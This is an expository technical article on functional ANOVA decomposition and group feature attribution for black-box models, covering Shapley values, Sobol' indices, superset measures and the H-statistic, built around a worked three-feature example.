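# Functional decomposition of black-box models: effects of feature groups and the interactions between them

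## A model's output as a sum of effects

Functional decomposition means writing a function of many variables as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, a function of each variable by itself, and functions of pairs, triples and larger sets of variables that act together. In machine learning, people use it to explain the output of models that are too complicated to follow step by step. If the variables come in groups, some terms of the sum draw on variables from more than one group. Anyone who wants a single score for each group has to decide how to assign those terms to the groups, and there are several defensible ways to do so.

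### Black-box models and groups of features

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of inputs x₁, …, x_d, called features, and returns an output, such as a predicted house price or the probability of a disease. In a linear model, each feature has one coefficient, which describes most of the feature's role. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) contrasts linear models with tree ensembles and deep networks, which carry out too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role by inspecting the parameters. Such a model is called a black box, and an analyst studies it by querying it with any input and recording the output. Methods for explaining black boxes therefore assume very little about f. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, makes no assumption about its structure.

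A feature group is a set of features that the analyst treats as one unit. A partition divides all the features into groups so that each feature belongs to exactly one group.

Features often fall into natural groups before any analysis begins. A categorical variable such as blood type usually enters a model as a one-hot code, with one column of zeros and ones per category, and a score for the "type AB" column alone means little. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) gives this example, along with sensor data and time-lagged copies of one variable. Language models have the same problem because they receive text as tokens, which are often only fragments of words, but a user is more likely to care about a word, a sentence or a document. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) therefore puts all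 the tokens of one retrieved passage into a group, while *TokenShapley* (2025) scores each token separately and adds up the scores to get a figure for the sentence. Treating tokens as a group is generally not interchangeable with adding up their separate scores.

Correlated features are another reason to group. If two sensors record nearly the same quantity, a method may split the credit between them so that neither looks important. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) handles this by scoring near-duplicates as a group.

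Grouping features also reduces computation. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) point out in *groupShapley* that the computation needed for a popular score, the Shapley value, grows exponentially with the number of things scored, so gathering 50 features into 5 groups reduces it by a factor of more than 10¹³. This saving matters even more for models that take in both images and text. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) deals with inputs of thousands of tokens, for which exact calculation is infeasible.

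The analyst still has to choose the groups. For a model of house prices, Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning, such as the attributes of the house, its luxury amenities and its locality, or by statistical dependence. They see no gold standard, and think it can be informative to explain the same prediction under several groupings. The choice can also affect the scores of single features. In a fraud-detection example in *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a method that divides the credit among groups and then divides each group's share among its members gives the features different scores from a method that ignores the grouping.

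### The decomposition, and why it is not unique

For a model with d features, the general decomposition is

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summed over all subsets S of {1, …, d}.

Here x_S stands for the features in S, and the component f_S depends only on those features. The component for the empty set is a constant, a component for a single feature is a main effect, and a component for two or more features is an interaction. An interaction describes how the model combines its inputs. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) stresses that this has nothing to do with whether the inputs are correlated. Two independent features can interact strongly, and two nearly identical ones may not interact at all.

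A set of d features has 2ᵈ subsets, so each added feature doubles the number of components. Ten features give 1,024 components, including 45 for pairs of features and 120 for triples.

A harder problem is that the equation does not pin the components down. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

It seems natural to read off two main effects and one interaction. But for any numbers α and β the same function is equal to

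−αβ + (1 + β)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂ + (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β),

as one can check by multiplying out the last term. Recentring the features inside the product moves weight between the product and the main effects, and the output stays the same for every input.

| α, β | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| 1, 1 | −1 | 2x₁ | 2x₂ | (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) |
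| −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) |

In the bottom row, the main effects are zero. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to make the point. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, an analyst who starts from the top row will attribute a third of the variance of f to the interaction, while one who starts from the bottom row will attribute all of it to the interaction.

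The same paper gives an example with two yes/no features. Once the main effects account for as much of the output as possible, the logical operations AND and OR have the same interaction up to its sign, although they look like different kinds of interaction. Each equals a constant, plus two main effects, plus or minus a quarter of the same centred "exclusive or" term, which is +1 if the features differ and −1 if they agree.

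A black-box model has no readable formula that shows the effects of its features, and even a known formula can mislead. The chapter *Functional Decomposition* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example f = x₁x₂ for two positive features. The formula contains only an interaction, but raising x₁ raises the output whatever the value of x₂, so it would be odd to deny x₁ an effect of its own. The chapter also describes a trick that works for any model. One can choose the smaller components arbitrarily and define the component for the full set of features as whatever is left over. The components then add up to the model's output, but they are worthless as an explanation. Analysts therefore have to add conditions, for instance that every effect averages to zero, before it makes sense to ask how large an interaction is.

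### A running example

A small model with three features is enough to show most of what can go wrong with group scores:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃.

The features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses a close relative of this function. In both functions, each term in the formula is one effect under the usual conditions. The groups are A = {x₁, x₂} and B = {x₃}, and the case to explain is x = (1, 1, 1), where the output is 11. The average output over all cases is 0, so the difference to explain is 11.

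| Where the effects lie | Terms | Value at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside A | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inside B | x₃ | 1 |
| Between A and B | 2x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃ | 8 |

Group A has no interaction of its own in this model because the coefficient of x₁x₂ is zero. The term 6x₁x₂x₃ contains both members of A, but it counts as a between-group interaction because x₃ is in B. Of the 11 units, 8 do not belong to any single group.

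### Removing a feature from a fixed model

An analyst can't see these terms in a black-box model, but can compare its outputs with and without a feature. Because a model that takes three inputs returns no output when given only two, the analyst has to simulate the feature's absence. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods rely on some such simulation, and they catalogue the ways of doing it.

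The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace its value with a fixed one, called the baseline, such as zero, the feature's mean, or a grey patch in an image. Another way is to average the model's output over many values of the missing features. The analyst can draw those values from the data without regard to the remaining features (marginal removal), or draw only values that plausibly go with them (conditional removal). If the remaining features describe a two-year-old child, marginal removal of "height" will include adult heights, whereas conditional removal will use only heights plausible for a child that age. A third way, which takes more computation, is to train a separate model for each subset of features.

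Each of these choices gives a value function v, where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Alternatively, v(S) can measure the model's performance, such as its accuracy. Chen and colleagues insist on this step because the scores come from game theory, which applies to a machine-learning model only once v is defined.

Under this definition, a feature's score can depend on how the data code it. In one of their examples, a linear model makes a prediction from height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for all three. A man's gender receives a score of 0 if the data code "male" as 0 and −10 if they code it as 1, although the two versions of the model give identical predictions for everyone. Averaging over the data avoids this arbitrariness, but Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional removal then differ whenever the features are dependent.

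In the running example the features are independent, and no feature appears squared or in any other curved form. Marginal removal, conditional removal and a baseline at the mean then all agree, and at (1, 1, 1) they give:

| Known features | none | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

For instance, when x₁ and x₃ are known, the terms x₁, x₃ and 2x₁x₃ contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the terms containing x₂ average to zero.

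### The Shapley value

Eight numbers are manageable, but a thousand features would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so most methods condense v into one score per feature. The best-known score comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who wanted to measure what each player in a cooperative game is worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it by a random line-up. The players enter one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each player's contribution in a given order is the increase in v at the moment of entry, and the Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all orders. As a formula, for player i among d players,

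φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i.

In one of Shapley's examples, each player owns a single glove. A pair sells for one dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and one right glove, the players can enter in two orders, and whoever enters last completes the pair and adds the whole dollar. Each player is last in one of the two orders, so each gets 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove joins, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each, because there are now more right gloves than left ones.

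The same game can be defined with a model's features as the players. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline for both features, setting either feature alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, and each feature receives ½. If the baseline is instead x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, then x₂ receives 1 and x₁ receives 0. Both calculations are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines.

In the running example there are three players and six orders. Feature x₁ adds 1 when it enters first (two orders), 1 when only x₂ precedes it, 3 when only x₃ does, and 9 when it enters last (two orders), so its average is 24/6 = 4. The same calculation gives 3 for x₂ and 4 for x₃, and the three values add up to the total, 11. The Shapley value is the only rule whose values always add up to the total and that also treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player whose entry never changes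 v, and gives each player in a sum of games the sum of their values in the separate games. Equivalently, it divides each set's dividend, the part that its members produce jointly and no smaller set produces, equally among those members.

Jullum and colleagues use groups of features as the players instead of single features, which gives the group Shapley value. With A and B as the players, A adds 2 if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, for an average of 6. B adds 1 if it enters first and 9 if it enters second, for an average of 5.

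### Three ways in which group scores can be inconsistent

Scores for the same group can differ because they count its interactions with other groups differently. On its own, A contributes 2, but removing it from the full model lowers the output from 11 to 1, a loss of 10. Fumagalli and colleagues call the first score the pure effect, the second the full effect, and scores that count a share of the interactions, such as the Shapley value, partial. The pure effect excludes the 8 units of between-group interaction, the full effect includes them all, and the group Shapley value of 6 includes half. Au and colleagues define a similar pair of scores for predictive performance, one for a group on its own and one for a group in the presence of the others.

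A group's score can also differ from the sum of its members' scores. The group Shapley value of A is 6, but its members have Shapley values of 4 and 3, which sum to 7. Jullum and colleagues call this sum the post-grouped Shapley value. The sentence scores in *TokenShapley* are post-grouped values, so they may differ from the scores the sentences would get if each were treated as a single player.

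Finally, totals can change when the partition changes. Suppose someone splits A, so that x₁ and x₂ enter as separate players. Together the two features now receive 7 instead of 6, and the score of B falls from 5 to 4, although the model, the case and the feature x₃ are the same. The 7 appears again because splitting A leaves only single features in this small example. A group of ten could be split into two groups of five, and the total could change without any feature being scored individually. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study this in markets for training data, where the players are batches of data and the scores may determine payments. An owner could raise its income by dividing the same data among several shell companies.

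## Functional ANOVA for independent features and groups of features

Scores for a group disagree because they treat its interactions with other groups differently. Comparing the scores requires a definition of those interactions that does not depend on how the model's formula is written. When the features are independent, functional ANOVA provides this definition and measures the size of each interaction by the variance it adds to the model's output.

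### From Hoeffding to Hooker

Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces analysis of variance (ANOVA) to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, who divided the variance of a measured quantity among all the sets of factors in an experiment where each factor took a few fixed levels. Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948) studies statistics that average a function over all pairs, triples or larger selections from a sample, such as Gini's mean difference, the average gap between two observations. Owen credits Hoeffding's paper with extending ANOVA from grids of levels to functions of continuous variables.

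Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 by writing the function as a series of simple building blocks and grouping the blocks that used the same variables, whereas Hoeffding's method starts with the whole function and averages parts out of it. In the early 1990s Sobol' used the variances of the parts to measure the importance of the inputs to computer models, and engineers and physicists adopted these measures. Giles Hooker applied the decomposition to machine learning in 2004, to find out how much of a black-box function one would lose by dropping some of its interactions.

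### Building the effects

Suppose that the features are independent and the output has finite variance. For a set S of features, let m_S(x_S) be the average output when the features in S have the values x_S and all the others vary at random. With independent features, this is the value function that both marginal and conditional removal produce. The effects come out of these averages one size at a time:

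- The constant is the overall average, f_∅ = E[f(X)].
- The main effect of feature j is f_j = m_j − f_∅.
- The interaction of features j and k is f_jk = m_jk − f_j − f_k − f_∅.
- In general, f_S = m_S − Σ f_T, summed over all the smaller sets T inside S, including the empty one.

So the recipe for any effect is to average over the absent features and then subtract everything that smaller sets already account for.

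If f = x₁x₂ and the two features have means 2 and 5, the constant is 10. Averaging over x₂ gives 5x₁, and subtracting the constant leaves a main effect of 5(x₁ − 2). Similarly, x₂ has the main effect 2(x₂ − 5). Subtracting the constant and both main effects from x₁x₂ leaves the interaction (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 5). So x₁ has a main effect even though f is just a product of the two features.

In the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃, every feature has mean 0, so averaging over a feature removes each term that contains it. The recipe therefore returns the formula's five terms as the effects.

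### Why the variances add up

The key property of the decomposition is that an effect averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever the values of the others. To see why, suppose we average m_S over x_j for a feature j in S. Because x_j is independent of the other features, the result is m_{S∖j}, the average output when x_j is unknown too. Since m_S is the sum of the effects f_T over all subsets T of S, we can also average it effect by effect. The effects without j don't change, and they already add up to m_{S∖j}, so the effects that include j must average to zero in total. All of these except f_S belong to smaller sets, so if the property holds for smaller sets, it also holds for f_S. It holds for single features because f_j is m_j minus its mean, and it therefore holds for larger sets by induction on their size.

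Two effects are orthogonal if their product averages to zero. If S and T are different sets, one of them, say S, contains a feature j that the other lacks. When we average the product f_S f_T over x_j first, f_T stays constant and f_S averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero.

The variance of f is the average square of the sum of all the non-constant effects. Multiplying out the square gives the square of each effect plus the products of different effects, and the products average to zero. That leaves

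Var(f) = Σ σ_S², summed over all non-empty sets S, where σ_S² is the variance of f_S.

The argument relies on independence in the step from m_S to m_{S∖j}. When the features are dependent, that step fails, and as Fumagalli and colleagues point out, the effects are no longer orthogonal and their variances no longer sum to the total variance.

The zero-average property also makes the decomposition unique, so weight can no longer move freely between main effects and interactions. Suppose another decomposition also has components that average to zero over each of their own features. Averaging f over all the features outside S removes every component that uses any of them, so the components that use only features in S must add up to m_S. This holds for every S, so solving for the components from the empty set up to larger sets gives the same f_S as before.

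In the running example the variances are:

| Effect | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | 2x₁x₃ | 6x₁x₂x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 36 | 43 |

At the point (1, 1, 1), the three-way interaction accounted for 6 of the 11 units to explain, or 55%. It accounts for 84% of the variance, because variance depends on the squares of the coefficients. Positive and negative effects can also offset each other at a single point, while variances cannot cancel. Explaining one prediction can therefore give a quite different impression of how much the groups interact than explaining the model's overall behaviour, even when both explanations are correct.

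### From features to groups

With two groups A and B that together contain all the features, the effects fall into three bundles:

- F_A is the sum of all the effects whose features lie inside A.
- F_B is the sum of those inside B.
- F_AB is the sum of all the effects that involve at least one feature from each group.

The model is then f = f_∅ + F_A + F_B + F_AB. The bundles share no effects, so they are orthogonal and their variances add up to the variance of f. In the running example, F_A = x₁ + x₂ has variance 2, F_B = x₃ has variance 1, and F_AB = 2x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃ has variance 40.

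The bundles can be computed without the individual effects. The effects inside A and the constant add up to m_A, so F_A = m_A − f_∅. The same holds for B, and F_AB is the remainder. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (Broto, Bachoc and colleagues, 2018) applies Hoeffding's decomposition directly to the groups, treating each one as a single input made up of several numbers. The groups must be independent of each other, but features in the same group may depend on each other in any way. This is useful because correlation is a common reason for grouping features. With k groups, the decomposition has 2ᵏ terms, one for each set of groups.

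The term F_AB is zero exactly when the model is groupwise additive, which means that f(x) = g(x_A) + h(x_B) for some functions g and h. One direction is immediate: if F_AB is zero, then f is a constant plus F_A plus F_B. For the other direction, suppose that f = g + h. Averaging over the features in B gives m_A = g + E[h], and averaging over those in A gives m_B = h + E[g]. Since the constant is E[g] + E[h], it follows that F_A = g − E[g] and F_B = h − E[h]. These and the constant already add up to f, so nothing is left for F_AB. (Strictly speaking, F_AB may still differ from zero on a set of inputs with probability zero.)

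When the model is not groupwise additive, f_∅ + F_A + F_B is still the groupwise additive function closest to it in mean squared error. F_AB averages to zero over A and over B, so it is orthogonal to every function of one group alone, and no choice of g and h can reduce the error below the variance of F_AB. With independent groups, F_AB is therefore the pure interaction, in the sense that Lengerich and colleagues use for single features. In the running example, the best groupwise additive approximation leaves 40 of the 43 units of variance unexplained.

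Groupwise additivity greatly reduces the number of conditional variances to estimate. Broto and colleagues mention an industrial study in nuclear safety with twelve inputs in two independent groups of six. They modelled the output as linear, so the groups could not interact. Twelve inputs would have required 2¹² = 4,096 conditional variances, but the two groups needed only 2⁶ + 2⁶ = 128. For models that are not groupwise additive, they suggest estimating the variances of the group-level terms first. If the term for a set of groups is close to zero, an analyst can skip the finer effects inside it.

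### Closed and total indices

Sobol' indices express these variances as shares of the total. The closed index of a group A adds up the variances of all the effects inside A:

Clo(A) = Σ σ_S² / Var(f), summed over the non-empty sets S that lie inside A.

The total index adds up the variances of all the effects that involve A in any way:

Tot(A) = Σ σ_S² / Var(f), summed over the sets S that contain at least one member of A.

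*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) attributes the closed index to Sobol' and the first use of the total index to Homma and Saltelli in 1996. Every effect either involves at least one feature in A or involves only features outside A, so Tot(A) = 1 − Clo(−A), where −A is the set of features outside A.

The closed index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the values of the features in A. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the values of all features except those in A. According to *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024), closed indices are usually used to find the input whose measurement would reduce uncertainty the most, and total indices to find inputs that can safely be fixed at an arbitrary value. A total index is zero only if the model does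 not depend on the group, but a group with a closed index of zero can still matter a great deal through its interactions with features outside it. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) therefore treats a large closed index as a sign that the group is important and a small total index as a sign that it is not.

To see the indices in raw outputs, let each feature in the running example be +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1 as required. The model then has only eight possible outputs:

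| x₁, x₂ | Output if x₃ = 1 | Output if x₃ = −1 | Average | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 11 | −7 | 2 | 81 |
| 1, −1 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| −1, 1 | −7 | 7 | 0 | 49 |
| −1, −1 | 3 | −7 | −2 | 25 |

The eight outputs have mean 0 and mean square 43, so their variance is 43. The values in A determine the row, and the row averages have variance 2, so the closed index of A is 2/43. The variance within the rows, which is due to x₃, averages 41, so the total index of B is 41/43. The column averages are 1 and −1, with variance 1, so the closed index of B is 1/43 and the total index of A is the remaining 42/43.

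| Group | Closed index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| A = {x₁, x₂} | 2/43 (5%) | 42/43 (98%) |
| B = {x₃} | 1/43 (2%) | 41/43 (95%) |
| Sum | 3/43 (7%) | 83/43 (193%) |

A has a closed index near zero but a total index near 100%, because it acts almost entirely through its interaction with B. The closed indices sum to about 93 percentage points less than 100% because neither includes the between-group interaction F_AB, and the total indices exceed 100% by the same amount because both include it in full. Either gap therefore equals the share of F_AB, which is 40/43. Both columns would add up to exactly 100% if the model were groupwise additive.

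With three or more groups, the shortfall of the closed indices and the excess of the total indices can differ. The shortfall still counts every between-group interaction once, but the excess counts an interaction among three groups twice, because that interaction appears in three total indices. If each feature of the running example forms its own group, the closed indices again sum to 7%, but the total indices sum to 277%. The excess of 177 points consists of 4/43 for the two-way interaction and twice 36/43 for the three-way one. The closed indices are therefore the right choice for measuring the share of variance due to interactions between groups. The sum of the total indices is the average number of groups that an effect involves, weighted by variance.

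When every feature is its own group, Hoyt and Owen call that average the mean dimension. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, they found mean dimensions from 1.35 to 2.0 across the ten inputs to the network's final step, one for each digit. They conclude that the network mostly uses pixels one, two or three at a time, and that interactions among a hundred or more pixels cannot be meaningfully large. This is encouraging for describing networks by their simpler effects, but the calculation requires independent inputs, so it describes the network's response to images with independently drawn pixels, which are unlikely to look much like digits.

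Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance!*, make the inputs independent by construction. To explain a network's output for a single image, they divide the image into regions and fade each region towards a baseline, such as black, by a random amount. These random amounts are the inputs to the analysis, and the theory applies because the computer draws them independently. The results describe how the output responds to fading parts of this one image and don't directly describe variation among real images. Fel and colleagues measure interaction by the difference between a region's total index and its index on its own. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears affected the network's output, but only if an eye was visible. Hiding one region at a time can miss such a dependence. For example, hiding one eye in a picture of a face may barely change the output, but hiding both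 the eye and the mouth may change it drastically.

*The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) describes how the closed index can also act as a value function. For independent groups, each resulting Shapley value lies between the group's closed and total indices.

### Estimating the indices from pairs of runs

A standard method estimates the closed index of A with only two model runs per draw. Fixing the values in A, averaging the output over many values of the other features, and repeating this for many values of A would take far more runs. The standard method draws a case x at random, then makes a second case y that keeps the values of x in A and takes fresh, independent values for all other features. It then runs the model on both cases.

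Once the values in A are fixed, the two outputs are independent draws with the same mean, m_A. Their product therefore averages to the mean square of m_A, and subtracting the squared overall mean leaves the variance of m_A. In other words,

Cov(f(x), f(y)) = Clo(A) · Var(f).

The same pairs of runs also give the total index of the features outside A:

½ E[(f(x) − f(y))²] = Tot(−A) · Var(f).

If redrawing the values of the features outside A hardly changes the output, those features hardly matter. Hoyt and Owen credit the first formula to Sobol' and the second to Jansen, whose estimator did well in a comparison they cite. Fel and colleagues also use Jansen's estimator, with points that cover the range of inputs more evenly than random draws. In their tests, the explanations were as good as or better than those of the best existing methods, with about half as many runs of the network.

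With N draws, this costs 2N runs for one group, whether the group has two features or two thousand. For several groups, Hoyt and Owen's designs for single inputs carry over directly if one replaces whole groups at a time:

| Design | Runs for k groups | k = 5, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs for every group | 2Nk | 10,000 |
| Radial: compare one starting case with k altered cases | N(k + 1) | 6,000 |
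| Winding stairs: replace one group after another in a continuing chain | Nk + 1 | 5,001 |

If the five groups contain 50 features in all, scoring every feature separately with the radial design would take 51,000 runs.

A design that needs more model runs can sometimes be more efficient. If an analyst adds up the total indices to see how far they exceed 100%, the errors in the separate indices add up as well. In the radial design, one extreme output at a starting case enters the estimates for all the groups, so the errors tend to have the same sign. Hoyt and Owen show that this does no harm for additive functions, where using new pairs wastes about half of the runs. For products of features with occasional extreme values, using new pairs can be better even though it takes more runs.

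Small closed indices are particularly hard to estimate. In the version of the running example with features of +1 and −1, the covariance estimate of A's closed index has a standard error of about 1.6 after 1,000 draws, even if the analyst already knows that the mean output is zero. The true value is 2, so the estimate may well be zero or negative. The squared-difference estimate of B's total index has a similar standard error, about 1.8, but the true value is 41, so the same runs estimate it to within a few percent. The difficulty matters most for strongly interacting groups, which have small closed indices and large total ones. Owen adds that the simple covariance estimate has a slight downward bias when the mean is estimated from the same data, which matters when the index is small. An alternative by Saltelli and Mauntz avoids this bias but requires three runs per draw.

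### Hooker's superset measure

A gap between the closed and total indices of a group shows that it interacts with something, but with three or more groups it does not show with what. Hooker's superset measure addresses this. For a set S of features, it adds up the variances of the effect of S and of every larger effect that contains S:

Υ_S² = Σ σ_T², summed over all the sets T that contain S.

In the running example, the measure for x₁ and x₂ is 36, although the effect of exactly those two features is zero, because they interact only in combination with x₃. Owen describes the measure as the loss from dropping every interaction that contains S, which is the relevant loss when simplifying the model. Here, removing every term that contains both x₁ and x₂ loses 36 of the 43 units, whereas deleting only the x₁x₂ term loses nothing.

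For two groups, the corresponding measure adds up the variances of all the effects that involve both. When A and B together contain all the features, it is the variance of F_AB, which is 40 in the running example. If there is a third group, C, the measure also includes the effects that involve A, B and C together, so a high value for A and B may be due to an interaction among all three.

*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) notes that estimating superset importance does not require the full decomposition. For two groups, it takes four runs per draw:

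Υ_AB² = ¼ E[( f(x) − f(x with new A) − f(x with new B) + f(x with new A and new B) )²].

An effect that does not involve A has the same value in the first two runs and the same value in the last two, so it cancels. An effect that does not involve B cancels in the same way. Only effects that involve both groups remain, and each enters as four uncorrelated values, so the formula divides by four. The estimate is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. For a groupwise additive model it is exactly zero, with no sampling error.

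### The H-statistic

A more familiar measure in machine learning is the H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Its building blocks are partial dependence functions, which are the averages m_S estimated from a data set by marginal removal. Friedman and Popescu test whether a single feature interacts with any of the others. If a group A takes the place of the feature, the statistic becomes

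H_A² = Σ [ f(xᵢ) − m_A(xᵢ) − m_−A(xᵢ) ]² / Σ f(xᵢ)²,

where both sums run over the rows xᵢ of the data and each function has had its mean subtracted. The numerator is the part of the output that no sum of the two partial dependence functions reproduces.

For independent groups, H_A² estimates the share of the variance due to F_AB, which should be 40/43, or 0.93, for group A in the running example. This share equals A's total index minus its closed index, so in this setting the H-statistic adds no information beyond these indices. It also requires more computation, because its averages need the model's output for every combination of A-values from one row with the other features' values from another row. That takes N² runs for N rows, so 1,000 rows require a million runs, compared with a few thousand for the Sobol' indices.

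Friedman and Popescu also have a version for two particular features, which again extends to groups:

H_AB² = Σ [ m_AB(xᵢ) − m_A(xᵢ) − m_B(xᵢ) ]² / Σ m_AB(xᵢ)².

Because m_AB averages over all the features in neither group, it removes interactions that need a third group before the comparison is made. If each of the three features in the running example is its own group, then for x₁ and x₂ the average over x₃ is x₁ + x₂, so H² is zero, while the superset measure is 36. Friedman and Popescu provide a separate statistic for three-way interactions, but an analyst who looks only at H² for pairs will miss the largest interaction in this model.

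The denominator of the pairwise version causes a different problem, because it can make H² large for an interaction that contributes little to the variance of the whole model. For x₁ and x₃, the average over x₂ is x₁ + x₃ + 2x₁x₃, with variance 6, of which the interaction supplies 4. So H² is 0.67, although this interaction accounts for only 9% of the variance of the whole model. That share can be arbitrarily small even when H² is 1. In the model f = 100x₁ + 0.1x₂x₃, the features x₂ and x₃ affect the output only through their interaction, so H² for them is 1, but they contribute about one millionth of the variance. Friedman and Popescu are aware of this and suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model when the question is how much an interaction matters. The original denominator remains useful for detecting interactions that are weak overall.

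An estimated H-statistic can also be above zero because the training data were noisy. To estimate how large it would be by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, create artificial data sets by adding its shuffled errors to its predictions, and train a full model on each. The H-statistics of these models serve as the reference for the original one. In a test with 5,000 cases and 100 features, only eight features affected the outcome: three interacted with each other, two others interacted as a pair, and three had separate effects. After subtracting the average H-statistic from ten artificial data sets, the method singled out the five interacting features. To test for interactions between groups, the first model would have to be groupwise additive. The procedure also requires retraining, so someone who can only query a finished model cannot use it.

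When features are nearly collinear, a flexible model can represent a curved effect of one feature as an interaction between that feature and its near-duplicate. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious because the true relationship does not contain them. The trained model does contain them, however, so someone who wants to explain the model rather than the world should count them.

Dependence between features also causes problems in the statistic itself. Partial dependence combines one group's values with another's from unrelated rows, and some of these combinations never occur. Hooker (2007) warned that, when inputs are dependent, common diagnostics can put far too much weight on a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, find that a decomposition based on partial dependence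 can also contain an interaction term that is only a sum of simpler functions when features are dependent.

Suppose that two sensors always agree and read 0, 1 or 2 equally often. A model returns the sum of the readings, plus an extra amount c if one sensor reads 0 and the other reads 2. Because the sensors never disagree, the model is a plain sum on the data. The partial dependence functions still include the impossible combinations, which gives H² = c²/27. For c = 3, this attributes a third of the variance to interaction. For c = 6, it attributes 133%, although a share of variance cannot exceed 100%.

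## Decomposing a model when its features are dependent

The two sensors that always agree are an extreme case of dependent features, which most data sets contain. A house's floor area, for example, tends to rise with its number of rooms. Averaging and subtracting still gives effects that add up to the model's output, but the effects are generally no longer orthogonal, so the output's variance includes their covariances as well as their variances. The effects also depend on how the analyst averages over the absent features, so the same model has several competing decompositions.

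### Three decompositions of a linear model

Fumagalli and colleagues define one decomposition for each of the main ways to remove a feature from a fixed model. The recipe for the effects stays the same, and only m_S, the output when the analyst knows just the features in S, changes:

- Baseline decomposition: m_S = f(x_S, b_−S), where b holds the baseline values.
- Marginal decomposition: m_S = E[f(x_S, X_−S)], with the absent features drawn from their joint distribution.
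- Conditional decomposition: m_S = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Both versions preserve the dependence among the absent features, but only the conditional version preserves the dependence between the absent and known features.

If f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ½, the decomposition with a baseline of 0 has main effects 3x₁ and x₂ and no interaction. The marginal decomposition is the same, because it averages each feature without regard to the other, and both means are 0. The conditional decomposition differs because x₁ carries information about x₂. Given x₁, the expected value of x₂ is x₁/2, so the main effect of x₁ is 3x₁ + x₁/2 = 3.5x₁. Likewise, the main effect of x₂ is 2.5x₂. These main effects sum to 3.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ instead of f, so the interaction is −0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂.

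| Decomposition | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at 0 | 3x₁ | x₂ | 0 |
| Marginal | 3x₁ | x₂ | 0 |
| Conditional | 3.5x₁ | 2.5x₂ | −0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ |

So the conditional decomposition contains an interaction even though the function has no product term. For coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ, this interaction is −ρ(β₂x₁ + β₁x₂). It corrects for double counting, since each main effect includes part of the other feature's contribution. The conditional decomposition of a groupwise additive model can likewise contain an interaction between two dependent groups.

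The variance of f is 9 + 1 + 3 = 13, where the 3 comes from the covariance of 3x₁ and x₂. The conditional effects have variances of 12.25, 6.25 and 3.25, which add up to 21.75, so their covariances must contribute −8.75. Fumagalli and colleagues show that if the value function is the variance of m_S, the dividend of a set is the variance of its effect plus the covariances between different effects whose features together make up the set. For the pair x₁ and x₂, that is 3.25 − 8.75 = −5.5. A variance cannot be negative, so this number no longer measures the size of an interaction. It is negative because the features are partly redundant, with each predicting much of what the other contributes.

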